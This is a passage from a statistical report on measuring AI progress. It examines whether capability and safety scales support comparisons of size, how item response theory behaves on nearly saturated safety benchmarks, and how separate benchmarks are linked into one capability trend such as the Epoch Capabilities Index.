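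Very contorted scales can produce almost any answer, so it helps to know how much distortion a reversal requires. In a preliminary paper, *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, Nielsen (2015) assumes that the true scale lies within a fixed distance of the published one and calculates the worst error this could cause. The existence of a gap at a given time was usually robust. To reverse the black-white reading gap in one survey, the two scales had to differ by at least 2 standard deviations somewhere, and some gaps could not be reversed at all. Changes in gaps were much more fragile. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations could reverse the trend in the reading gap between children from high- and low-income families, and a large enough difference reversed every trend Nielsen examined.

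Flawed scales have misled researchers. Early data releases from the ECLS-K gave the estimated number of questions a child would answer correctly (the number-right score), and later ones added an ability score, based on item response theory and calculated from the same answers. *Do Test Score Gaps Grow Before, During, or Between the School Years?* (von Hippel and Hamrock, 2016) reports that from first to eighth grade, the gap between poor and non-poor children nearly doubled in mathematics and more than tripled in reading on the number-right score, but shrank by a quarter in both subjects on the ability score. The test had few easy questions and many of medium difficulty. Better-off children reached the medium range sooner, so their lead in number-right scores grew sharply even when their lead in ability did not grow.

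Von Hippel and Hamrock also describe a dispute over the California Achievement Test. On its older forms, the spread of children's scores at least doubled between first and eighth grade. After the publisher changed the forms and the scoring method in 1985, the spread shrank over the same grades. One possible reason is that the old method assumed that all questions separate strong and weak pupils equally well. If questions for older children separate them twice as sharply, scores from that method will show the spread of ability doubling.

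Across three datasets, von Hippel and Hamrock found that gaps grew by an average of only 3% in reading and 4% in mathematics on ability scales. On the flawed scales, most reading gaps at least tripled and most mathematics gaps at least doubled. This is strong evidence that the earlier growth was largely an artefact of scoring, but weaker evidence that the true gaps stayed constant, because the distances between scores on an ability scale depend on an assumed curve. Results also differed between samples measured on similar ability scales. The black-white reading gap grew by a fifth in the ECLS-K but by three quarters in another large dataset, and von Hippel and Hamrock could not explain the difference.

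All these studies compare two groups on one test, so any rescaling has to apply to both groups. Whatever the scale, one group is ahead if its whole distribution of scores is higher, and the gap has narrowed if the leading group's scores fall while the trailing group's rise. Capability and safety have no common test, so one can stretch each scale separately. Even "capability is ahead of safety" has no meaning in the scores alone, because we can't rank a mathematics score against an honesty score as we can rank two pupils' mathematics scores. Nielsen's reassuring result about gap levels therefore doesn't carry over, and findings about gap changes are more fragile for capability and safety than for pupils.

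### Whether AI capability has a good y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem exists even for capability alone, which has "no good y-axis". The argument has four premises:

1. Claims that progress is exponential, or slowing, or has made a big leap are about the sizes of improvements. They require an interval scale of capability.
2. Existing measures record something related to capability, such as benchmark scores, wins against other models or the length of tasks that a model can complete. None of them records capability itself.
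3. A better result usually indicates a more capable model, but equal steps in the result need not be equal steps in capability.
4. Statistical models that convert scores into a trait get their distances from the curve that the analyst assumes. If each benchmark may follow a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

Lewis concludes that current measures can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The table at the start of this section makes the first premise hard to deny.

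Lewis illustrates the third with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a human. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a larger advance than all previous progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the update added 1.3, while the rise from one minute to 293 took more than eight. Lewis thinks doublings are closer to what people mean by ability, but allows that working time itself might be the better measure.

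The Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, is a serious challenge to the fourth premise. It is the formula from the beginning of the report, in which the chance of a pass depends only on θ − b. If it holds, a gain of 1 logit multiplies an AI model's odds of passing by 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. On most other scales, the same step would multiply the odds by different amounts depending on where it began. The Rasch model's equal steps are more than a convention, because real answers can contradict the model.

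Lewis points out that the model requires every item to have the same discrimination. Real items vary, which is why Land and Bikel's formula gives each item its own. Evaluators could choose only items that fit, but they would then be measuring a narrower set of tasks. Even with a perfect fit, the scale measures only the odds of answering such questions correctly, and an AI model with 1,000 times the odds of solving programming puzzles is not obviously 1,000 times better at programming.

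The Rasch model also can't be used to determine whether progress is steady or exponential. It can be written in terms of log-odds or odds, and its predictions are the same either way. But a step that adds a fixed amount to ability in log-odds multiplies ability by a fixed factor in odds, so a straight line on the first scale becomes an exponential curve on the second.

With separate Rasch scales for capability and safety, evaluators could at least make a precise claim, such as that the odds of passing tripled on the safety items and rose tenfold on the capability items. But that claim would apply only to those two sets of items. If evaluators replaced the safety test with one that measured the same trait half as sharply, every safety gain in log-odds would halve, even though the models behaved the same.

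Accepting Lewis's conclusion need not mean giving up all judgments about distances. Nielsen considers three students who score 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The student with 1500 is plausibly closer in ability to the one with 1510 than to the one with 1000, even if the exact ratio means nothing. Lewis also accepts that people can sometimes rank differences by size. He considers whether AI measurement might develop as thermometry did. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists only gradually developed a theory for deciding which readings to trust. AI has no comparable theory yet, and its measures disagree much more than thermometers did.

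### Remedies that might work for two traits

One response is to use only the order of scores. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, recommend statistics that stay the same under any order-preserving rescaling. A simple one is P, the chance that a randomly chosen later score is higher than a randomly chosen earlier one. A value of 50% means no overall trend. Ho converts it to a distance with the formula

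V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into probits. V is the number of standard deviations that would separate two bell curves of equal width with the same P.

Ho used V to compare trends on two different kinds of test, the closest parallel in education to comparing capability and safety trends. American states reported rising scores on their own tests, which had consequences for schools, but the lower-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) often showed less improvement. In 82 comparisons between 2003 and 2005, the average trend was +0.115 on state tests and +0.031 on NAEP, and the state trend was more positive in 62 of them. The choice of scale cannot explain this difference, although Ho had to estimate parts of the score distributions from published summaries. Ho warns against assuming that one trend must be the true one, because the tests may cover different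 material or motivate pupils differently.

The method carries over to AI, but it measures improvement only relative to the differences among models of the same year. Suppose a random 2026 model has a 90% chance of beating a random 2025 model on a capability test and a 70% chance on a safety test. V is then 1.8 for capability and 0.7 for safety. If developers vary widely in how much they invest in safety, the older and newer models overlap more and V for safety is smaller. The release of many small, cheap models could lower V for capability even if progress at the frontier didn't slow. If every new model beats every old one, P is 100% and V is infinite, so V can't show how large the improvement was. The method also can't compare models tied at the top of a saturated test, because the test no longer ranks them.

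Bond and Lang show that even when a comparison of ranks is stable, interpreting it can require a judgement about value. In one of their examples, the ranks of two groups compare the same way before and after a year of school. But the children have advanced through different levels, so whether the gap is unchanged depends on how much each level is worth.

A more ambitious solution is to convert scores into an outcome with its own units. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. Random error in a test makes it a worse predictor of later education, which pulls predictions towards the average and makes the gap between Black and white children look too small. Without a correction, the gap appeared to grow rapidly in the early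 school years. After correcting for this error, they found a roughly constant gap from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of education in reading and nearly a year in mathematics.

This is the only one of these remedies that could give capability and safety a common unit of size. If researchers knew how much additional harm from misuse higher capability scores predicted, and how much less harm higher safety scores predicted, they could compare the two in expected injuries or financial losses. The comparison would leave out whatever else capability or safety is good for. It would also need a long record of outcomes. Bond and Lang could follow children into adulthood, but developers replace AI models within months and people keep changing how they use them. Even for schools, Von Hippel and Hamrock don't see how an outcome that researchers measure only once can settle how a gap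 changes over time.

A third possibility is to measure each trait against a named reference step. One could define the improvement between two particular models as one unit of capability and one unit of safety, and express later growth as a multiple of it:

(c₃ − c₂)/(c₂ − c₁) compared with (s₃ − s₂)/(s₂ − s₁)

The arbitrary units cancel, so this works for two different traits if both have interval scales. But it shows which trait has sped up more since the reference period, not which has grown more. If safety hardly improved during that period, a modest later gain will look enormous.

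Reference steps also fail when the scales are only ordinal. Suppose capability goes from 0 to 2 to 5 and safety from 0 to 1 to 2. The second step is 1.5 times the first for capability and equal to the first for safety. Replacing each capability score x with log₂(1 + x) keeps the scores in the same order, but capability's second step is then only 0.63 times its first, which puts it below safety. Schools have a version of this problem when they describe one group of students as a year of learning ahead of another. Von Hippel and Hamrock object that children learn more slowly as they get older, so a year of learning becomes a smaller unit and a constant gap in ability appears to grow.

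Using thresholds avoids the need to measure distances on a scale. Evaluators can choose a level on each test and record when models first reach it, such as when a model can carry out a certain cyberattack and when models resist a certain set of misuse attempts. Stretching a scale changes the threshold's score but not which models are above it. The delay between the two dates is measured in months, which are the same length for both traits. Lizka also considers benchmarks better suited to tracking milestones than to measuring speed.

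Choosing the thresholds is difficult. Ho found that between 2003 and 2005 the share of Arizona's fourth-graders above an official NAEP reading level rose by one percentage point or fell by two, depending on which of the three levels one used. Comparing two tests requires two thresholds, and someone who has already seen the results can choose a pair that makes safety appear to arrive early or late. A seven-month delay between the two dates is therefore informative only if there is a separate reason why models with that level of capability need that level of safety.

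## What can item response theory recover near the maximum score?

Item response theory (IRT) places AI models on a trait scale with no upper limit, so it can separate models whose percentage scores are almost the same. But a model near the maximum score fails very few items, and those failures are nearly all the evidence about how far up the scale it belongs.

### The two-parameter formula

Most recent IRT studies of AI benchmarks extend the Rasch formula by giving each item its own discrimination a as well as its difficulty b:

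P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A model whose ability is 2 units above an item's difficulty passes that item 73% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, 88% if a is 1 and 98% if a is 2. Other versions of the formula use fewer or more item properties, up to four in Land and Bikel's 4PL (four-parameter logistic) version.

| Version | Item properties | What it allows for |
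|---|---|---|
| 1PL (Rasch) | b | Some items are harder than others |
| 2PL | a, b | Some items separate models more sharply |
| 3PL | a, b, c | Weak models pass some items by guessing |
| 4PL | a, b, c, d | Even the best models fail some items, for example because of a wrong answer key |

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared the four versions on eight safety benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected the 1PL's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. Adding a guessing rate improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters on only one benchmark, and adding an upper limit did so on none. But the evidence against the 1PL is mixed, because it still scored better on seven of the eight by BIC, a measure of fit that heavily penalizes extra parameters.

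Under the 1PL, models that take the same items and pass the same number of them always get the same θ, so θ only re-expresses the raw score. Psychometricians call this the sufficiency of the sum score, and a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab gives it as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. The 2PL uses a weighted score instead. If x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the most likely θ is the one at which

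Σ a·x = Σ a·P(θ)

with both sums running over all the items. Two models with equal raw scores can therefore get different values of θ if one of them fails more discriminating items. Surprisingly, the difficulty of the failed items makes no difference when both models take the same test. Failing three hard items costs as much as failing three easy ones with the same discriminations.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, illustrate this weighting with the government and politics questions in MMLU. When they plotted θ against the average probability that each model gave to the correct answer, the models fell into several curved bands, one made up mostly of descendants of the Mistral models. When they weighted the average by discrimination, the bands nearly merged into a single curve.

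The choice between 1PL and 2PL may hardly affect rankings. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted both to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, and the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. However, the best run solved 79% of the tasks, so this result provides little evidence about models near the maximum score.

### Fitting the formula

Analysts have to estimate both the models' trait levels (θ) and the items' properties (a and b). One method, joint estimation, holds the items' properties fixed and finds the best θ for each model, then holds the θ values fixed and finds the best a and b for each item, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves the predicted pass rates unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and every b while halving every a. Analysts therefore have to fix the scale themselves,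 for instance by setting the mean of the models' θ values to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) explains that joint maximum-likelihood estimates of the items need not converge on the true values, however many models take the test, because each additional model adds another unknown θ. Marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, avoids this problem by assuming a distribution for θ, usually a bell curve, and averaging over it while estimating the items. It then estimates θ for each model. Variational inference, a faster alternative, finds an approximate distribution of plausible values for all the unknowns.

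### Information and standard error

An item's information is the amount it contributes to the precision of θ. Under the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

and the standard error of θ is 1/√(total information), where the total is the sum over all items. Information is highest when P is 50%, since the outcome is then hardest to predict. The table applies the formulas to a test of 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0.

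| θ | Expected score | Expected failures | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

In the lower rows, the total information nearly equals the expected number of failures. An improvement from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is 3.3 times the standard error of the difference between the two models, so the test would usually detect it. An improvement from θ = 4 to θ = 5 is only 0.7 times the corresponding standard error. Measuring a model at θ = 5 as precisely as the test measures one at θ = 0 would take about 3,800 of these items.

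More discriminating items make this worse if they are too easy. Doubling a to 2 halves the standard error at θ = 0, from 0.20 to 0.10, but raises it at θ = 3 from 0.47 to 1.0, because a model at that level now passes nearly every item.

Existing benchmarks seem to have this shortage of hard items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) fitted the 4PL to 11 benchmarks and found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities above 3. Yet the strong models' ranking on the 1,000 most informative items agreed well with rankings based on human preferences (a rank correlation of 0.90), while their ranking on all 41,871 items agreed poorly (0.24). This is some of the best evidence that IRT can find real differences between models on nearly saturated tests, although it comes from a handful of models.

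Faulty items reduce the information further. If each of the 100 items has an upper limit of 95%, so that even a perfect model fails it one time in twenty, the standard error at θ = 3 rises from 0.47 to 0.68. At θ = 5 it triples from 1.2 to 3.7, because most failures at that level now come from the items' faults. The 4PL can allow for this in principle, but the limits are hard to estimate. On several of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks, the 4PL fitted worse than the 3PL. Since the 3PL is a special case of the 4PL, this means the software didn't find the best 4PL fit. Their preference for the 2PL is sensible with about 170 models, but it isn't evidence that the items are free of faults.

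### Why a perfect score has no finite estimate

If a model passes every item, a higher θ always makes its results more probable under the 2PL, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite θ. To satisfy the equation for the weighted score, every P would have to equal exactly 1.

Analysts usually get a finite answer by adding a prior, a distribution that describes which trait levels are plausible before the test. A common choice is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is then the θ at which the prior's pull towards 0 balances the perfect score's push upwards. With the 100 items from the example, the estimate depends heavily on the prior's width.

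| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate of θ for a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.2 |

The model gave the same 100 answers in each row. With the narrowest prior, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.49, less than half the change that results from doubling the prior's width. The formula adds the prior's information to the test's, so under this prior the standard error can never exceed 1, even if the test provides no information.

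### Do trait estimates separate models at the ceiling?

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, make the most direct claim that they do. They fitted the 2PL separately to six safety benchmarks. For four of these, they took results for 77 or 82 models from HELM Safety, a public collection of evaluations, and they ran the other two themselves on 29 models. They counted a response as a pass only if it was fully safe, used variational inference to estimate the item parameters, and then estimated each model's θ with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

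One of the benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, has 1,000 prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. Of the 77 models, 67 scored above 95% on it, yet their θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that models with scores as close as 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units of latent safety.

Most of that distance appears without IRT. The log-odds of 0.957 are 3.1 and those of 0.999 are 6.9, so the two scores are almost 4 logits apart. This gap isn't strictly comparable to the gap in θ, because a unit of θ equals a logit only on items with a discrimination of 1. But any scale that stretches the top of the range would show a large separation. IRT also hardly changed the order of the models, as the rank correlation between θ and the raw safety score was at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

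The lowest score, 0.957, means 43 failures and the highest, 0.999, means one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The size of the gap in log-odds is much less certain because it depends on so few failures. One more failure would have lowered the top model's log-odds by 0.69, compared with only 0.02 for the model with 43 failures.

Models close together at the top are harder to tell apart. Suppose one fails a single prompt and another fails seven different ones. Their scores are 0.999 and 0.993, and their log-odds differ by almost 2. Yet if the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant by the conventional standard. Errors by the AI judge that marked the responses would add to the uncertainty, as would changes in a model's responses between runs. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran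 models twice on another safety benchmark, Do-Not-Answer, the typical model got a different mark on 2.8% of the items. The range from 0.957 to 0.999 covers only 4.2% of the prompts, although models near the ceiling probably vary less between runs.

The prior also affects the distances. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 would put about 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 87% of the models were above that value. The prior fits this group badly, and it pulls hardest on the models furthest from 0. With the items held fixed, a wider prior would have put the top model even higher.

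Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of θ but don't report its values for the 67 models. They check that the fitted item response formula reproduces the share of models that pass each item, and on Anthropic Red Team it does so very closely. But this check uses the same answers as the fitting and averages over the models, so it can't show whether the distances between the safest models are right. A better test would be to estimate θ from half the prompts and see whether it predicts failures on the other half more accurately than the raw score does.

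The weighted score can help distinguish two models with the same number of failures, since failures on more discriminating items are better evidence of a low trait level. But this requires good estimates of how well each item discriminates, which are hard to get from benchmark data.

### Many items and few models

Tests for people often have dozens of items and thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have many items and few models. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 items. The 2PL must therefore estimate two properties of each item from 29 pass-or-fail results. Zhou and colleagues estimated four properties per item from only 12 models.

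In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in θ was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, while the error in the items' properties was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. Halving the error in a discrimination estimate therefore takes four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but does not increase the number of models.

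With too few models, some parameter estimates diverge. If every model above a certain θ passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If nearly every model passes an item, as is common on a saturated benchmark, its estimated difficulty drifts towards minus infinity.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much damage this does and how much of it priors repair. They split up to 192 models at random into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the second half, because they had ranked highest partly by luck. Adding a log-normal prior on discrimination, which makes extreme values unlikely, and a normal prior on each item's intercept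 (its log-odds of a pass at θ = 0) raised retention to 68%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, retention rose from 38% to 76%.

The loss matters because information depends on the square of discrimination. An item that keeps 28% of its discrimination provides, at its own difficulty level, 8% of the information that the first fit estimated. One that keeps 68% provides 46%. A test made of such items would have standard errors 3.6 times as large as the first fit implied in the first case and 1.5 times as large in the second. The improvement is partly automatic, since the priors pull both halves towards the same values. But most of the other estimates barely changed, which suggests that the priors mainly restrained the extreme ones.

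Restraining discrimination doesn't always stabilize a 2PL fit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a 2PL fit to 15 models with a penalty on extreme discriminations. The discriminations stayed below 1.7, but the other estimates became extreme, with θ running from −15.9 to 11.1, and the fit never converged. The ranking of the models was still nearly the same as under the 1PL, so a study that reported only the ranking would have looked successful even though the distances between models were meaningless.

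*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more encouraging. Its item difficulties, estimated from 12 models, remained stable when any one model was left out. This is a gentler test than splitting the group in half, because each new fit still used 11 of the 12 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem more broadly, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut cites the paper's finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item properties well.

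Collecting more models helps less if many of them are related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they include only 869 distinct versions and 50 combinations of base family and size. According to the paper, this is harmless for estimating item parameters. Takayama and Shimizu are more cautious about the resulting standard errors, which assume that the models are independent.

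They also propose learning more from each model by recording the probability it gives to the correct answer, instead of only whether it passes. In their simulations, starting with 100 models that had only pass/fail results, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with only pass/fail results. Near the ceiling, these probabilities could distinguish a model that is barely right from one that is certain. But many commercial models don't provide them, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability to record.

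The standard error of θ should also include uncertainty about the items, but often it doesn't. Bulut reports a typical standard error of 0.14 logits for coding agents that each attempted 500 tasks. The calculation treats the estimated difficulties as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. This omission is minor for agents in the middle of the scale, but it could be serious at the ceiling, where most of the evidence comes from poorly estimated items.

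### Failures too rare to observe

A model that has never failed a safety test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at the 95% confidence level, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n. A model with no failures in 100 trials could still have a failure rate of about 3%, and one with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a rate of about 0.3%. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Near the ceiling, demonstrating each extra logit of safety takes about 2.7 times as many trials.

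This limit is also a check on the earlier estimates for a perfect score. On the 100-item test, a failure rate below 3% means a θ of at least 3.5. The narrowest prior gave an estimate of 3.4, which is below the lowest value consistent with the answers alone at this confidence level.

The trials must be independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the model. A thousand prompts that reword 50 requests may provide little more information than 50 trials, in which case the limit is about 6%.

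Evaluators can use IRT to predict how often a model will fail easy items from its results on harder ones, where it fails often enough to count. If a model passes half of a set of items with a difficulty of 7, its θ is about 7, and the 2PL predicts that it will fail only 0.09% of items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Because this prediction comes from the far end of the curve, it is sensitive to the easy items' discrimination. The predicted rate is 0.37% if their discrimination is 0.8 and 0.02% if it is 1.2. The prediction also assumes that the same trait governs both sets of items. If the model also fails at random on one in a thousand easy requests, for reasons unrelated to the trait, evaluators can't detect those failures from its success on the hard items.

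## Can old and new benchmarks be joined into one capability trend?

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators usually move on to a harder one, which leaves two short records instead of one long one. A model that scores 40% on the new test may be far more capable than one that scores 95% on the old test, but the percentages alone don't show this. Linking puts scores from different tests on one scale, which requires the tests to share either items or test-takers. AI benchmarks seldom share items, so researchers rely on models that have been scored on more than one test.

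In this made-up example, models B and C have scores on both tests. The items within each test are equally hard, and the old test's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope (discrimination) to 1 to fix the scale.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | 95% | 50% |
| D | not taken | 88% |

On the old test, B is at 2 logits and C is at 3. On the new test, B is 1 logit below the test's difficulty and C is level with it. The two models are 1 logit apart on both tests, so the new test also has a slope of 1. Its difficulty is 3, the same as C's position. D is 2 logits above that difficulty, so it is at 5, although it never took the old test.

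The distance between A and D depends heavily on B's and C's scores. If C had scored 73% on the new test, it would have been 2 logits ahead of B there instead of 1. The new test would then have a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5, and D would be at 3.5. This one change would shrink D's lead over A by 30%.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks in this way. (Anson Ho, the first author, is not the Ho who compared state tests with NAEP.) Their equation is the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

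score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small increase in capability takes models from failing most of the tasks to passing most of them. The equation doesn't include dates or computing power, so any steady trend over time comes from the scores.

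As with other item response models, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both arbitrarily by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit of capability therefore equals one logit on WinoGrande. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the results very little.

They had 1,324 scores for 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores because those models do little to connect the benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to best predict the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

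The table gives some of the resulting capabilities and the scores the equation predicts from them on WinoGrande and on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.4 and slope 4.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Imaginary hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 22% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 73% |

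Scores on both benchmarks barely change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the score on the hard benchmark rises by 51 points, while the WinoGrande score rises by only 4. The joined scale shows a modest gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and a larger one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Neither benchmark alone would show the correct relative size of these gains.

Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This estimate doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the model 100 times, the median was 0.54 and most results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

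They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to popular tests. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher when based on benchmarks that the leading laboratories report than when based on benchmarks they don't report. The difference equals about two and a half months of progress and was not statistically significant.

### What the joined scale leaves out

The method uses only a model's average score on each benchmark, so MMLU, with roughly 16,000 questions, counts as much as a test of a few dozen tasks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count twice without adding any information about the models. Ho and colleagues accepted this because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items, and they wanted to cover a wide range of difficulty.

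They also think the newest benchmarks are probably easier than the estimates suggest. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a small change in score could mean a large change in capability. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may seem more capable than it is until later results correct the difficulty estimate.

A single number also hides differences between developers. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can work out where a photograph was taken, several Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. The paper cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined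 with weak vision and mathematics.

The choice of curve matters less for a chain of benchmarks than for a single saturated one. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two versions fitted the data about equally well. On the straight line, a rise from 95% to 98% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 53%, whereas on the S-curve it counts as about eight times as much. The choice would therefore determine how much progress one sees on a single saturated benchmark. In a chain, another benchmark usually has scores in the middle range, where the two curves nearly agree. Both versions miss the actual scores by about 10 percentage points on average, so neither can reliably measure small differences between models.

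On the scale that includes earlier data, GPT-4 is 0.61 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is 0.99 units above GPT-4, even though the first step impressed many people more. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable.

### Testing for an acceleration

A long record lets researchers check whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the capabilities of frontier models. They estimated the position of the breakpoint from the data and counted a change in slope as an acceleration if the second line was more than twice as steep as the first.

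The method was tested on simulated models and benchmarks for which the true trend was known. When all the simulated models doubled their rate of progress, the method detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. Detection took about four times as long with four times that noise as with half of it. The method also found an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

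An alarm is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real one, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't (1/0.38). In that case, an alarm should raise a person's confidence that there was an acceleration from 50% to about 72%.

On the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The later slope is 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the change doesn't count as a detection. The simulations also assumed that benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, so they can't show how the method behaves when the kind of benchmark changes at the same time as the models.

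### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI continues this work as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same equation but rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As with any such scale, that equal spacing comes from the assumed curve.

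Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart in the original paper and are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one old unit is about 24 ECI points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is then 13 points a year, and the slopes before and after April 2024 are about 8 and 16 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found similar growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it.

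Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the record by type of model instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved by 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models by 6. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it, too close to tell with any confidence which of the four is best. The index did not yet include GPT-6 Astra.

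The individual scores suggest that reasoning models don't fully explain the acceleration. Among the models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, the best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11 points. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so error in its score could partly explain the flat first year. But if the pattern is real, non-reasoning models' scores also began rising faster, because either something besides reasoning improved the models or something changed in the tests.

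### Did the models speed up, or did the tests change?

Lewis argues that a change in the tests could explain the bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models ought to do well. In the fitted index, the slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024.

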